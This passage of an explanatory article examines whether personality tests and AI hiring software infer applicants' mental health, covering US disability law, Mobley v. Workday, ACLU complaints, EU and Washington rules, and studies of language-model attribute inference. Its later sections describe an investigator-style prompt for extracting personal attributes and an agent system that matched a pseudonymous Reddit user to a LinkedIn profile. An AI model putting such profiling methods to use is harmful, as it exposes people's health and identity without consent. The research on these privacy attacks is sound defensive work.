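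Someone with a score that fewer than one in forty healthy people would reach is still slightly more likely not to have the disorder than to have it. Helo Liis Soodla, the Estonian study's lead author, says in Neuroscience News that many people whose traits might predict poor mental health report feeling very well, and that many who become ill had traits that gave no sign of it. A cut-off on such a score can still exclude most of a group, as with the paranoia scale in *Karraker*.

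### Do normal and disordered personality lie on the same scales?

In 2019, the industrial psychologists Melson-Silimon, Harris and colleagues warned their profession that ordinary personality tests might one day count as medical examinations. They noted that clinicians had traditionally treated a personality disorder as a category that a patient either fits or doesn't, but many researchers now think it is an extreme position on the same scales that describe everyone. If so, a questionnaire that measures the ordinary range of a trait also gives information about the disordered end. If clinicians came to rely on such questionnaires for diagnosis, the tests would begin to meet some of the EEOC's seven factors for identifying a medical examination.

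Good evidence supports the psychological half of this argument. *Screening Out Neurodiversity*, a philosophy paper about autism and hiring tests, cites a 1995 study by Trull and colleagues that found strong correlations between the MMPI, which the Seventh Circuit ruled medical, and the NEO-PI-R, a five-factor questionnaire that employers are generally thought to be free to use. The paper concludes that the practical difference between the two kinds of test "almost vanishes".

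Diagnosis has changed less. The DSM-5, the fifth edition of the psychiatrists' diagnostic manual, includes a model that rates how impaired someone's personality is and which harmful traits they have (Thimm, 2025). But the model appears in Section III as an alternative, while the older categories remain among the official diagnoses in Section II.

Some industrial psychologists replied that they found the common scale convincing but considered the legal danger speculation about what courts might do. They have a point, because many ordinary measurements lie on the same scale as an illness. For instance, an employer can time applicants as they run, even though heart disease may cause a very slow time. The EEOC's staff have also long said that traits linked to impairments are not themselves impairments. A court that followed this reasoning would ask what the employer's particular questionnaire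 was for, because a shared scale would not establish its purpose.

But the reply deals only with the ban on medical examinations. The ADA's screen-out rule applies whether or not a test is medical, and a shared scale makes the test much more likely to exclude people with disorders. The psychologists' evidence is therefore more useful to an applicant who brings a screen-out claim than to one who hopes to extend *Karraker*.

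### Kyle Behm and the seven employers

The best-known dispute over a five-factor test began in 2012, when Kyle Behm, a young man with bipolar disorder, applied online for hourly jobs and seven companies turned him down. *Screening Out Neurodiversity* recounts that someone at Kroger, a supermarket chain, told him a personality test called Unicru had "red-lighted" him. He recognised some of its questions as similar to ones clinicians had used to diagnose him.

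ABA Journal's *Do job personality tests discriminate?* gives examples of statements that employers put to applicants at the time, including "Over the course of the day, I can experience many mood changes" and "I am always happy". A person with bipolar disorder who answers the first one honestly comes close to describing a symptom. The five-factor model describes ordinary personality, but vendors have to write questions to measure it, and some of those questions resemble ones a psychiatrist might ask.

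Behm's father Roland, a lawyer, filed charges with the EEOC on his son's behalf. The agency added the complaints against Kroger and the pet-shop chain PetSmart to an existing investigation into whether personality tests discriminate against people with conditions such as depression and bipolar disorder. Two of the seven companies settled, and the hardware chain Lowe's said it would work with a mental health institute on tests that don't weed out people with mental disabilities. The EEOC's inquiry was apparently still open when *Screening Out Neurodiversity* appeared.

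An earlier case, under state law, got quicker results. In 2011, the Rhode Island Commission for Human Rights found probable cause to believe that a test used by the pharmacy chain CVS revealed mental health disabilities. CVS agreed to drop several statements, such as "you change from happy to sad without any reason". Removing the most clinical questions makes a test less intrusive and should narrow the gap between groups somewhat, but it won't eliminate the gap, because the Estonian researchers still found correlations after correcting for such overlap.

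### The EEOC and Kronos

The EEOC's longest dispute over this kind of test concerned a physical disability. Ellin (2012) reports in *Woman Sues Over Personality Test Job Rejection* that Vicky Sandy, who had hearing and speech impairments, applied in 2007 to work as a cashier, bagger and stocker at a Kroger store in West Virginia. She took a 50-question customer service assessment meant to show whether she would be friendly and communicate well with customers. The software company Kronos, which had bought Unicru in 2006, made the assessment.

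She scored 40%. The report on her answers described her as less likely than other applicants to "listen carefully, understand and remember", and suggested that the interviewer listen for clear enunciation. The report could therefore point an interviewer towards her hearing disability even if no question mentioned hearing. Kroger did not hire her and stated in court documents that her low score was part of the reason.

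The EEOC wanted to know how the test affected disabled applicants in general, so it subpoenaed Kronos. The company resisted, and the dispute twice reached the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court. In 2010, the court let the agency seek material that went beyond West Virginia and the jobs Sandy had applied for, but not information about race, which her charge hadn't mentioned. Its 2012 decision covered the material's confidentiality and who should pay to produce it.

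Neither decision settled whether the test was lawful. After five years, the agency and the company were still arguing about access to the evidence. According to *Screening Out Neurodiversity*, Kronos said it did not track possible bias against people with mental disabilities, so the agency could not simply have asked for the relevant pass rates.

### How well the tests predict performance

Employers use these tests because they receive more online applications than their personnel departments can read, and a questionnaire is cheap. Many managers also believe in the tests. In a 2011 poll by the Society for Human Resource Management that Ellin cites, 18% of 495 personnel professionals said they used some kind of personality test, and 71% of those who did thought such tests could help predict behaviour at work or fit with the organisation. Michele St. Laurent, a recruiting manager, told Ellin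 that a test works best alongside a good CV and a solid interview.

*Screening Out Neurodiversity* relies on a 2017 review by Hughes and Batey, which found that the Big Five personality traits together account for only 5–7% of the variation in measures of job performance. Conscientiousness, among the more useful traits, has a correlation of about 0.15 with supervisors' ratings and 0.10 with objective measures, according to a 2001 review by Barrick, Mount and Judge.

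The same model can be used to calculate how much an employer gains from a correlation of 0.15. If the employer rejects the 30% of applicants who score lowest on conscientiousness, the average rated performance of the rest is about 0.07 standard deviations higher. A test that used all five traits and accounted for 7% of the variation would raise it by about 0.13. Even this may be worthwhile for a company that hires thousands of people, since the test costs so little. But in the table above, a conscientiousness cut-off that produces the smaller gain also excludes 69% of people with the disorders that Kotov and colleagues studied.

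Employers could use personality tests in better ways. In 2007, Ones and colleagues responded to researchers who wanted employers to abandon the tests by pointing to particular traits and facets that predict particular kinds of performance. Hughes and Batey call it "indefensible" to screen people out on a personality test alone, but they recommend tailoring parts of a test to a careful analysis of the job. Unstructured interviews predict performance about as poorly as the five traits do, and autistic applicants often find them very hard, so an employer that replaced its questionnaire with them might not treat disabled applicants any better.

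### The legal and ethical cases against the tests

Timmons bases her legal argument on the weakness of this evidence, which makes it harder for an employer to defend a test under the screen-out rule. Vendors often say their tests meet the rule because their algorithms compare each applicant with the company's top performers in the same job. Timmons replies that this comparison may only perpetuate the exclusion of people with mental disabilities, and that a low score doesn't necessarily mean someone cannot perform the essential functions of the job.

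This argument is persuasive against a general-purpose questionnaire but less so against a test that a vendor has validated for one job. A vendor might show, for example, that people who stay calm under pressure make better emergency dispatchers. The employer would still have to consider accommodations, but Timmons's objection to copying the personalities of existing staff would be much weaker.

*Screening Out Neurodiversity* makes an ethical case, mainly about autism. It cites a 2018 meta-analysis by Lodi-Smith and colleagues, with almost 4,000 participants, in which autistic people scored lower on all five personality traits (with emotional stability as the reverse of neuroticism). The link was strongest for extraversion and weakest for conscientiousness. In a 2014 study by Schriber and colleagues, a statistical model using only the five scores correctly classified 70% of people as autistic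 or non-autistic.

The paper goes too far when it concludes from this that the tests discriminated against Lydia Brown, an autistic person who had applied for many jobs that required a test and got none of them. About 2.2% of American adults are autistic. If the model is right 70% of the time for both autistic and non-autistic people, then among 1,000 applicants it will correctly flag about 15 autistic people and wrongly flag about 293 others, so only 5% of those it flags will be autistic. The evidence supports a claim about autistic applicants as a group, but it can't show why particular employers turned Brown down.

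The stronger part of the ethical argument is about how the tests measure personality. Answering the questions requires people to judge their own minds, which many autistic people find difficult. Some questions ask what other people think, including four of the eight statements in one altruism scale. An honest person whom others have treated badly will lose points on a statement such as "Most people I know like me". Autistic adults also seem less inclined than others to manage their reputations, so they may give true answers where other applicants give flattering ones. In each case, the applicant's score falls for a reason that may be unrelated to how she would do the work.

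A vendor can rewrite a question that relies on guessing other people's opinions. But according to the paper, it cannot make the scores statistically independent of autism, because clinicians diagnose autism partly from the patterns of behaviour that the traits describe. A score with no connection to the diagnosis would no longer measure the trait. The same argument applies to neuroticism and depression. A vendor that wanted equal pass rates would have to change the cut-off, change the weight on the trait, or stop measuring it.

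The paper therefore suggests two other remedies. Regulators could demand evidence that a test predicts performance in the particular job, as French law does by requiring a "direct and necessary link", or applicants could have the right to skip the test. Skipping it can hurt an applicant's chances, because it signals a disability. Ameri and colleagues sent out about 6,000 applications for accounting jobs in a field experiment, and employers expressed interest about 25% less often when the cover letter disclosed a disability. The two remedies also conflict, because the better a test predicts job performance, the harder it is to argue that an applicant should be able to skip it. For example, a slow typist can't expect to skip a typing test for a data entry job.

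## How does the law treat software that infers health?

The best-known US lawsuit over AI hiring software, *Mobley v. Workday*, began partly as a complaint about personality tests. Derek Mobley, who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screen applicants with Workday's software, and every company turned him down. He sued Workday in February 2023. A federal judge has ruled several times on what he and three later plaintiffs may argue, but nobody has proved that Workday's software estimated anyone's health or rejected anyone because of it.

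### Personality tests and the 2024 ruling

Workday asked the court to dismiss the case. At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they support a plausible claim. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarized Mobley's allegations in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Mobley alleged that many of the jobs required a Workday-branded assessment or personality test. He also alleged that these tests are likely to reveal mental health disorders, that people with depression and anxiety do worse on them, and that Workday's software uses the results to recommend whom to accept or reject.

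Judge Lin let Mobley's disability claim go ahead. The claim is one of *disparate impact*, meaning that a practice that looks neutral harms a protected group more than others. Mobley did not claim that the tests were medical examinations, so Lin did not need to consider *Karraker*, in which an appeals court judged a test by its design and effect rather than by the employer's stated purpose.

Much of her reasoning concerned the rejections. Mobley had been rejected every time, across many industries, even for a job much like the one he was already doing for the same company as a contractor. One rejection came at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. These facts suggest that software rejected him before any person read his application, but they give little indication of why. Mobley is also Black and over 40, and the same rejections support his claims about race and age. Only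 the allegation about the tests points to depression or anxiety in particular.

Workday also argued that a software vendor is not an employer. The ADA's definition of an employer includes "any agent" of one, and Lin decided that a vendor can be an agent if employers hand it a traditional hiring task, such as rejecting candidates. If an employer sorted applicants by age in a spreadsheet, the spreadsheet's maker would not be an agent, because its program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. If Lin's reading stands, applicants can sue the company that built a screening system, which usually knows far more about the system than the employer does.

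Mobley had also accused Workday of discriminating on purpose by race and age. Lin dismissed those claims because knowing that a tool has a bad effect is not the same as intending it. But she accepted that the software could plausibly "perceive" his race from his degree at Morehouse, a historically Black college, and his age from his graduation in 1995. A plaintiff could use the same reasoning to argue that software perceived depression from a two-year gap, although a gap is much weaker evidence of depression than a Morehouse degree is of race.

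According to the law firm Proskauer, a California appeals court ruled in *Husband v. Target* (2026) that an employer is not presumed to infer a mental disability that an employee has not disclosed. Target had dismissed Daniel Husband under its workplace violence policy, and he admitted that he had never told the company about his bipolar disorder. The rule makes sense for an employer that drew no inference, but it fits badly if the employer's software estimated an employee's condition. It is unclear whether that estimate would count as the employer's knowledge.

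### Cancer, asthma and medical leave

Jill Hughes, who joined the lawsuit later, has survived cancer and has asthma. On 6 March 2026, Lin dismissed Hughes's disability claim because the complaint contained "no factual allegations" about how Workday's products discriminate against people with physical disabilities, HR Dive (2026) reports. Lin allowed Hughes to amend the complaint.

In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, Bussing thought this was the one interesting part of the ruling. She found it plausible that a personality test could reveal anxiety or depression but doubted that hiring software could detect cancer or asthma. She also expected many more claims that AI had combined scraps of information to discriminate based on something an applicant never disclosed, and thought such a claim would succeed on different facts.

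Three weeks later, according to HR Dive, the plaintiffs filed new allegations that Workday's tools take in data such as interruptions in employment, medical leave, and patterns consistent with treatment and recovery, which are "commonly correlated" with conditions like cancer and asthma. This version of the claim doesn't depend on a test. If it succeeds for asthma, it should succeed for depression too, since depression also interrupts careers.

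On 22 June, Lin allowed the new allegations because they fell within the permission she had given in March. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, explains that Workday had argued the court never authorised a new theory of proxy discrimination for physical disabilities. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) accurately reports that Lin refused to dismiss a claim that the software can weed out applicants using "proxy indicators" of disability and illness, but it makes the ruling sound more important than it was.

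The ruling on proxies therefore depended on the scope of permitted amendments. Lin did not decide whether medical leave or career gaps reveal illness, whether Workday's software treats them as signs of illness, or whether doing so would break the ADA. HR Dive reports that Lin thought the new complaint had strengthened Hughes's claim by connecting her rejections to these patterns, but Lin was still assessing only what Hughes alleges.

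### Workday's denials and the missing evidence

Workday says the claims are false. In March it told HR Dive that its AI recruiting tools "are not trained to use — or even identify — protected characteristics". In June it said its technology looks only at job qualifications and its customers keep full control over hiring.

The screen-out claim could succeed even if all these statements are true, because software that looks only at qualifications such as work history may still mark people down for having been ill.

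Workday also says that it rigorously tests its products to confirm they don't harm protected groups. The plaintiffs asked for its bias-testing data, but in May a magistrate judge refused to order Workday to hand it over. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it. It isn't clear whether the data came from the tests that Workday mentions in public, but outsiders currently can't use it to check Workday's claim.

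Even full access might not settle the question for mental health. The EEOC's *The Americans with Disabilities Act and the Use of Software, Algorithms* (2022) points out in a footnote that a vendor testing a tool on employees or other subjects generally cannot know which of them have disabilities.

In September, the plaintiffs asked Lin to let them sue on behalf of classes of applicants, including disabled applicants. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that, according to figures the plaintiffs took from a Workday witness, employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers.

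These figures work out at about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had that chance of success, independently of the others, about one applicant in 2,600 would be rejected 100 times in a row, as Mobley was. But chances vary a great deal between people and jobs, and an applicant with a 2% chance each time would have a 13% chance of 100 straight rejections. Mobley's record is unusual enough to justify asking for evidence, which was all the 2024 ruling had to decide, but it is not strong evidence about the cause.

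Workday replied on 10 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company's brief names three disputed features. Candidate Skills Match compares a CV with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application matches a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters. None is a personality test, so a class claim about depression that concerned only these features would have to depend on the CV. The proxy theory may therefore matter more to Mobley's own disability claim than the tests he first complained about.

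Workday argues that a court would have to look at every employer separately, because each customer switches on and configures the features itself. It adds that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a feature and nearly 500 that had not. This is a fair argument against treating a rejection as a sign that the software affected the outcome. It doesn't show that the features are harmless, because most applications end in rejection or silence anyway. A useful test would compare pass rates for similar applicants with the features on and off. Lin will hear both sides on 9 March 2027.

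### The complaints about Aon and Criteria

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, has challenged two other vendors. In 2024 it filed a complaint against Aon, a large seller of hiring tests, with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive marketing. Mimbela and Akselrod, who work for the ACLU, write that Aon marketed its tests as "bias-free" although they discriminate by race and disability. They object to a personality test and a video interviewing tool that assess general traits such as positivity, liveliness and emotional awareness, and they link these traits to autism, depression and anxiety. The ACLU also filed charges with the EEOC against Aon and an employer on behalf of an autistic applicant.

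The FTC complaint has a practical advantage because it concerns the advertising. The ACLU doesn't have to identify anyone the test wrongly rejected if it can show that "bias-free" misleads employers. The EEOC's 2022 guidance supports the ACLU on this point. It explained that vendors who use the phrase have typically compared average scores by race or sex and adjusted the tool to reduce any difference. This does little for disabled people, because a disability may lower one person's score however well other disabled people do.

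In October, the ACLU (2026) asked California's Civil Rights Department to investigate Criteria Corporation over Emotify, a test meant to measure emotional intelligence by having applicants match facial expressions to descriptions of emotions. The ACLU alleges that Emotify closely mirrors clinical tests for autism and related conditions, and that it therefore probably counts as a medical or psychological examination and screens out autistic applicants. The complaint also raises concerns about Criteria's cognitive test, personality tests and AI video tools.

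Emotify is a harder case than the MMPI. Rent-A-Center used an actual psychiatric questionnaire, whereas the ACLU argues that Criteria's product resembles clinical tests. Olga Akselrod, an ACLU lawyer, calls using such a test early in hiring "patently unlawful", but that seems too confident. Criteria could reply that it designed Emotify to measure a skill that some jobs need, such as reading an upset customer's face, and a test's design matters a good deal under the EEOC's seven factors. The ACLU's screen-out argument is safer because it requires only evidence that autistic people who could do the job score badly.

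The ACLU's article on Aon and its press release on Criteria don't include replies from the companies, and both describe allegations rather than findings.

### Can software "seek" what nobody built it to find?

The EEOC's 2022 guidance was the agency's main attempt to decide when an algorithm "seeks information" about health and so counts as a medical examination. The EEOC wrote that an employer breaks the rule if, before making an offer, it uses a tool that "could be used to identify an applicant's medical conditions". But it also wrote that a personality test may ask whether an applicant's friends describe her as "generally optimistic", even though the answer may be related to some mental health diagnoses. These two statements are hard to reconcile, and neither this guidance nor the agency's 1995 guidance explained how to treat a tool that combines a hundred such answers.

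Taken literally, the phrase "could be used to identify" covers too much. Anyone can paste a CV into a general-purpose language model and ask whether the applicant has been depressed, so the model could be used to identify a medical condition. An employer therefore could not use it to read applications at all, even to check whether people have a driving licence. By the same logic, a company could not let a former psychiatric nurse work in its personnel department, because the nurse could also identify medical conditions.

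Judging a tool by what its developer designed it to do has the opposite problem. A developer may train a model to predict text, or to copy an employer's past hiring decisions, without thinking about health. By that standard, the tool would never count as a medical examination, even if it downgraded people with depression more reliably than the MMPI did.

A court could instead ask what the software computes when an employer uses it. A screening system would then be seeking health information if it estimates an applicant's condition and its score depends on that estimate. This test is closer to the ban's purpose, because such a system gives the employer the benefit of a diagnosis without asking for one. But it also has trouble with ordinary tests. A neuroticism score is already a rough estimate of whether someone has depression, so the court would still need a line between measuring a trait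 and estimating an illness, and the psychological evidence doesn't show where to draw it. Someone would also have to examine the inside of the model.

Courts will probably keep asking whether software was designed to infer health, since they can decide that from documents and testimony. The ban would still cover an employer who instructs a language model to flag applicants who seem emotionally fragile, because the instruction is good evidence of what the employer was looking for. It would mostly not cover software that infers health by accident, so the applicant would have to rely on the screen-out rule.

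### Guidance that is gone and a rule that remains

The 2022 guidance was more useful on screen-out. One of its examples is a chatbot that rejects everyone with a significant gap in their employment history. The EEOC wrote that if an applicant's gap came from medical treatment, the chatbot may screen her out because of her disability. Another example is the question about optimism, which an employer may lawfully ask. If someone with major depressive disorder answers it honestly and loses the job as a result, the test may still have screened her out unlawfully.

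The guidance also explained why *validation*, meaning evidence that a test measures or predicts something important for the job, is not enough. Suppose a test correctly predicts that an applicant with post-traumatic stress disorder would struggle with distractions in an ordinary office. She might do the job well with noise-cancelling headphones, which the employer may have to allow. The test predicts her performance under typical conditions, but the law requires the employer to consider how she would perform with a reasonable accommodation.

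The EEOC took this guidance off its website in January 2025, soon after President Trump returned to office. The agency had supported the plaintiff in *Mobley*, and Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the agency guidance it cited on AI and adverse impact was also later deleted. The 2022 document stated that it had no legal force and only applied existing rules, so its removal did not change what the ADA requires. But the removal leaves employers without worked examples and applicants without an official text to quote.

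The federal government has also turned against disparate impact more generally. An April 2025 executive order told federal agencies to deprioritize enforcing it. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion against the EEOC's reading of Title VII followed in June 2026. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old guidelines that help employers avoid unintentional discrimination in hiring. The description fits the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which, as the EEOC noted in 2022, never applied to disability.

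The ADA's screen-out rule is less vulnerable to constitutional challenge than Title VII's disparate impact rule. Both are in statute, Congress having written disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so the EEOC cannot repeal either by withdrawing guidance. The usual objection to disparate impact, which Justice Antonin Scalia raised in 2009, is that employers who fear liability for racial gaps will start to make decisions by race, which the Constitution rarely allows the government to encourage. Disability doesn't raise the same problem. The Supreme Court held in *City of Cleburne* (1985) that the government needs only a rational reason to distinguish by disability, and the ADA already requires employers to treat some disabled people differently by accommodating them.

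The rule's reference to "an individual" also helps applicants, since Title VII's version compares groups. In *Mobley*, however, Lin applied one standard to race, age and disability, and required a specific practice that caused a significant effect on a group. An applicant who wants to rely on the effect on her alone should plead it separately.

A hostile agency can still do harm by not bringing cases. Private applicants must file a charge with the EEOC before they sue under the ADA, but they can sue even if the EEOC doesn't support their claim.

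### California's rules

California has moved in the other direction with its Civil Rights Council's rules on automated hiring systems, which took effect in October 2025. The rules define a proxy as a characteristic or category closely correlated with a protected one, and they make clear that a company that screens applicants with software can be an employer's agent. Employers must keep data from these systems for four years. A court may consider whether and how well an employer tested its system for bias, which gives companies a reason to disclose their tests rather than keep them privileged.

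The word "closely" may limit how far the rules apply to mental health. A gap twice as common among people who have had depression is a loose proxy, since most people with a gap took it for some other reason. The rules on examinations are more promising. They treat a question, puzzle or game in an automated system as a possible medical or psychological inquiry if it is likely to elicit information about a disability. This standard depends on what the test is likely to reveal rather than what its designer intended, so the ACLU's complaint about Emotify may do better under state law than under the ADA.

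A state's law could also protect people who live outside that state. Maatman and colleagues explain that in the June ruling in *Mobley*, Lin held that applicants outside California may sue Workday under California's employment discrimination law, because the company allegedly designs and runs its screening tools from its headquarters there.

California's privacy regulator finished a separate set of rules in 2025. A business must complete a written risk assessment before it uses automated processing to infer a job applicant's or worker's health, including mental health, from systematic observation. The rules explicitly cover the inference itself but don't ban it.

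### Health data by deduction in Europe

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) regulates how an employer gets information about applicants and how it treats them, but no part of it forbids the employer from privately inferring that an applicant has probably been depressed. European Union law restricts the processing of the data itself. Under Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation may not process personal data concerning health, or several other sensitive subjects, unless an exception applies.

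The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has interpreted "sensitive data" broadly. Case C-184/20, decided in 2022, came from Lithuania, where the head of a publicly funded body had to declare his private interests, including his partner's name, for publication online. Although the form did not ask about sexual orientation, the Court held that publishing the partner's name counts as processing sensitive data, because a reader can deduce his orientation from it.

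Two later judgments extended the idea. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), which concerned data about people's visits to other websites, the Court held that the ban applies even if the revealed information is wrong or the company was not trying to obtain it. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it held that an online order for medicines that only pharmacies may sell is health data even without a prescription. The Court thought it enough that the medicine was probably for the customer, even though she might be buying it for someone else.

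Under these rulings, much of the American argument about whether software "seeks" information would be irrelevant in Europe. An employer could not defend a screening system by saying that nobody designed it to find depression, or that its inference was wrong.

But none of the three cases concerned hiring, and the Court has not said how strong the evidence must be for data to count as health data. A partner's name is almost conclusive evidence of sexual orientation, and an order for medicine is good evidence about someone's health, but a two-year gap in a CV that doubles the odds of past depression raises the probability only from 20% to 33%. If that makes a CV health data, then almost every CV is, and so are most shopping records and playlists. A court would probably look for a way to avoid this result. The sensible place to draw the line is where an organisation computes an estimate of someone's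 condition, because the estimate is new data about that person's health, however weak the evidence behind it.

An employer that inferred applicants' health would struggle to find an exception to the GDPR's restrictions on health data. Applicants can give explicit consent, but European regulators doubt that people who need a job can consent freely. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if another company relies heavily on it. A vendor like Workday might therefore find it harder in Europe to argue that only its customers make the decisions.

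### The ban on reading emotions at work

The EU's AI Act comes closest to banning software that infers someone's state of mind. Since 2 February 2025, the Act has banned selling or using AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces or schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's separate duties for high-risk systems, which include recruitment software, but left this ban in place.

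Under the Commission's guidelines of February 2025, the ban covers recruitment as well as existing staff, and the medical exception is narrow. For example, an employer may not use the exception to justify a system that detects burnout or depression among workers.

However, the guidelines limit the ban to systems that work from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a way of typing. The ban therefore covers a video interviewing tool that rates how cheerful an applicant sounds, but not software that infers depression from her cover letter, because her words are not biometric data. It would not protect the applicant with a gloomy questionnaire, a flat letter and a two-year gap, although the GDPR might. The guidelines don't bind the Court of Justice, and the article that contains the ban doesn't itself mention biometric data, so a court could read it more widely.

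### Washington's law on derived data

Washington State's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, deals with inference more directly than any of these laws. Its definition of health data includes information that a company derives from non-health data to link a person to a health condition, such as "proxy, derivative, inferred, or emergent data." The act also counts inferring data as collecting it. A company therefore needs a person's consent before it infers that she has depression, unless the inference is necessary for a service she asked for. It needs separate consent to share the result, and people can sue over violations.

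A retailer that estimated customers' mental health from their purchases would need permission even if it never shared the estimates or used them to change a price. The requirement depends on how the company uses the data, not on what it designed its software to do. A model that picks up signs of depression may fall outside the definition if nobody uses those signs to link a customer to the condition.

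The Act probably does not protect job applicants, because it covers people as consumers and excludes anyone "acting in an employment context". A mood-tracking app in Washington would need a user's consent to infer that she had been depressed, but an employer who inferred it from her CV probably would not.

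## How well can AI infer mental health from everyday data?

The lawsuits over hiring software have not established whether it estimates anyone's health, but researchers have measured how well AI can infer health conditions. Language models are very good at inferring facts such as where someone lives from ordinary writing. The evidence that AI can infer psychiatric conditions is much weaker, and many of the most impressive results come from studies of people who had already written about their illness.

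### From a comment to a ranked guess

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a Reddit user who complains about always getting stuck at an intersection on the way to work, waiting for a "hook turn". The comment doesn't name a city, but drivers make hook turns mainly in Melbourne, and the language model GPT-4 correctly guessed that the user lived there.

This kind of attribute inference takes little effort because nobody has to collect labelled examples or train a classifier. Someone collects a person's writing, pastes it into a prompt and names the attribute they want. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) reprints a typical prompt, adapted from Staab's, which has the model act as an expert investigator playing a guessing game, reason step by step about the text's content and language, and then give its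 top three guesses. The model combines the clues in the text with what it learned in training about the world and how different people write.

People in Melbourne are far more likely than people elsewhere to mention a "hook turn", a traffic maneuver used there, so the phrase is strong evidence of where a writer lives. Text written by people with depression rarely contains such strong evidence of the illness unless they name it or a drug for it. A model that is excellent at guessing cities may therefore still be poor at guessing diagnoses.

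### What the Reddit studies tested

Staab and colleagues tested how well nine language models could infer age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, location and place of birth from 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments. They did not test mental health, though they mention it as something a stalker might learn this way. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and its top three guesses included the right answer 95.2% of the time. It was most accurate on sex (97.8%) and least accurate on income (62.5%). The smallest Llama 2 model was right only 51% of the time overall, and the largest 66%.

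The researchers didn't know the Reddit users, so they had no independent record of the facts about them. They read the profiles themselves, wrote down what they could infer, and tested the models on the 1,066 labels they felt at least fairly certain about, which is about two per profile. They had rated roughly three-quarters of their original labels in the two easiest of five difficulty levels. The study shows that GPT-4 usually agrees with a careful reader who has found a clue, at about a hundredth of the cost. It didn't measure how often the reader is right or how much a typical person reveals.

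Newer systems can search for personal details without being told which attributes to look for. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, built AutoProfiler, a system in which four AI agents plan the search, fetch a user's posts, extract personal details and resolve contradictions. Using GPT-4, it inferred an average of 86 attributes for each of 250 very active Reddit users, including some about health. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 1,000 inferred attributes and accepted nearly all, but they too could only judge whether the posts supported the inferences. On synthetic profiles with known answers, AutoProfiler with GPT-5 scored from 79% for income to 98% for occupation. Those profiles covered only the eight attributes in Staab's study, so this test didn't measure accuracy on mental health either.

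Du and colleagues also matched one pseudonymous Reddit user to a single LinkedIn profile using the user's inferred location, occupation, education and gender. AutoProfiler had also inferred the user's marital status and a past family trauma. An employer could try the same matching in reverse, using an applicant's CV to find an anonymous account where she discusses her health.

### Traces in the numbers

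Software can also infer traits without stating a guess in words. In *Hidden Signals in Language*, Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) used a small model to turn more than a million Reddit comments into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text. They then trained simple classifiers on these to predict gender, nationality, age group and four personality traits, treating users' self-descriptions as the correct answers. They did not try to predict mental health, but their best result was for predicting which users of a bipolar disorder forum were under 25.

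The classifiers were scored with macro-F1, which measures how well a classifier finds each group without wrongly including others, averaged across groups. On average, they scored 0.232 higher than a rule that always guesses the most common group, but that rule is very easy to beat. With two groups of the same size, always guessing one of them scores 0.33, tossing a coin scores 0.50, and a classifier with the average improvement would score about 0.57.

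Agarwalla and Sayer also selected promising combinations of forum and trait before their final run, which makes the average look better. They do not describe restricting each author's comments to either the training or the test data, so the classifiers may have partly learned to recognise individual writers. The result is still good evidence that embeddings contain some information about a text's author, but a single comment seems to reveal little.

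### Depression in medical records

The best-known study of inferring mental health from everyday data, *Facebook Language Predicts Depression in Medical Records* (Eichstaedt, Smith and colleagues, 2018), used hospital records to determine who had depression. It covered 683 emergency department patients who agreed to share their Facebook posts, 114 of whom had a diagnosis of depression. According to Privacy International's *Researchers attempt to predict depression from Facebook posts*, the researchers matched each patient who had the diagnosis with five who did not. Their algorithm picked up on words suggesting hostility and loneliness and on frequent use of words like "I" and "me". It could predict a diagnosis up to three months before the diagnosis appeared in the records.

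The usual measure of accuracy here is the AUC, the chance that a model scores a random person with the condition higher than a random person without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The research group called its method a "rough" screening technology with an AUC of 0.69, in a tweet quoted in *Social Impact of Psychological Research on Well-Being Shared in Social Media*. *Natural Language Response Formats for Assessing Depression and Worry* reports the study's AUC as 0.72 and gives 0.70 as the threshold for "sufficient" discrimination.

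If scores follow a normal distribution, an AUC of 0.69 means the two groups' average scores differ by about 0.7 standard deviations. That is between the low and high estimates for neuroticism scores (0.57 and 1.65), so years of Facebook posts may predict depression no better than a personality test does.

Predicting a diagnosis before it appears in the records stops the algorithm from relying on posts about it. But someone may write about feeling depressed or seeing a therapist long before a hospital records anything. The records also miss people who never sought help, and Medical Xpress notes that some recorded diagnoses fall short of the standard of a structured clinical interview. It adds that all the patients came from an urban area.

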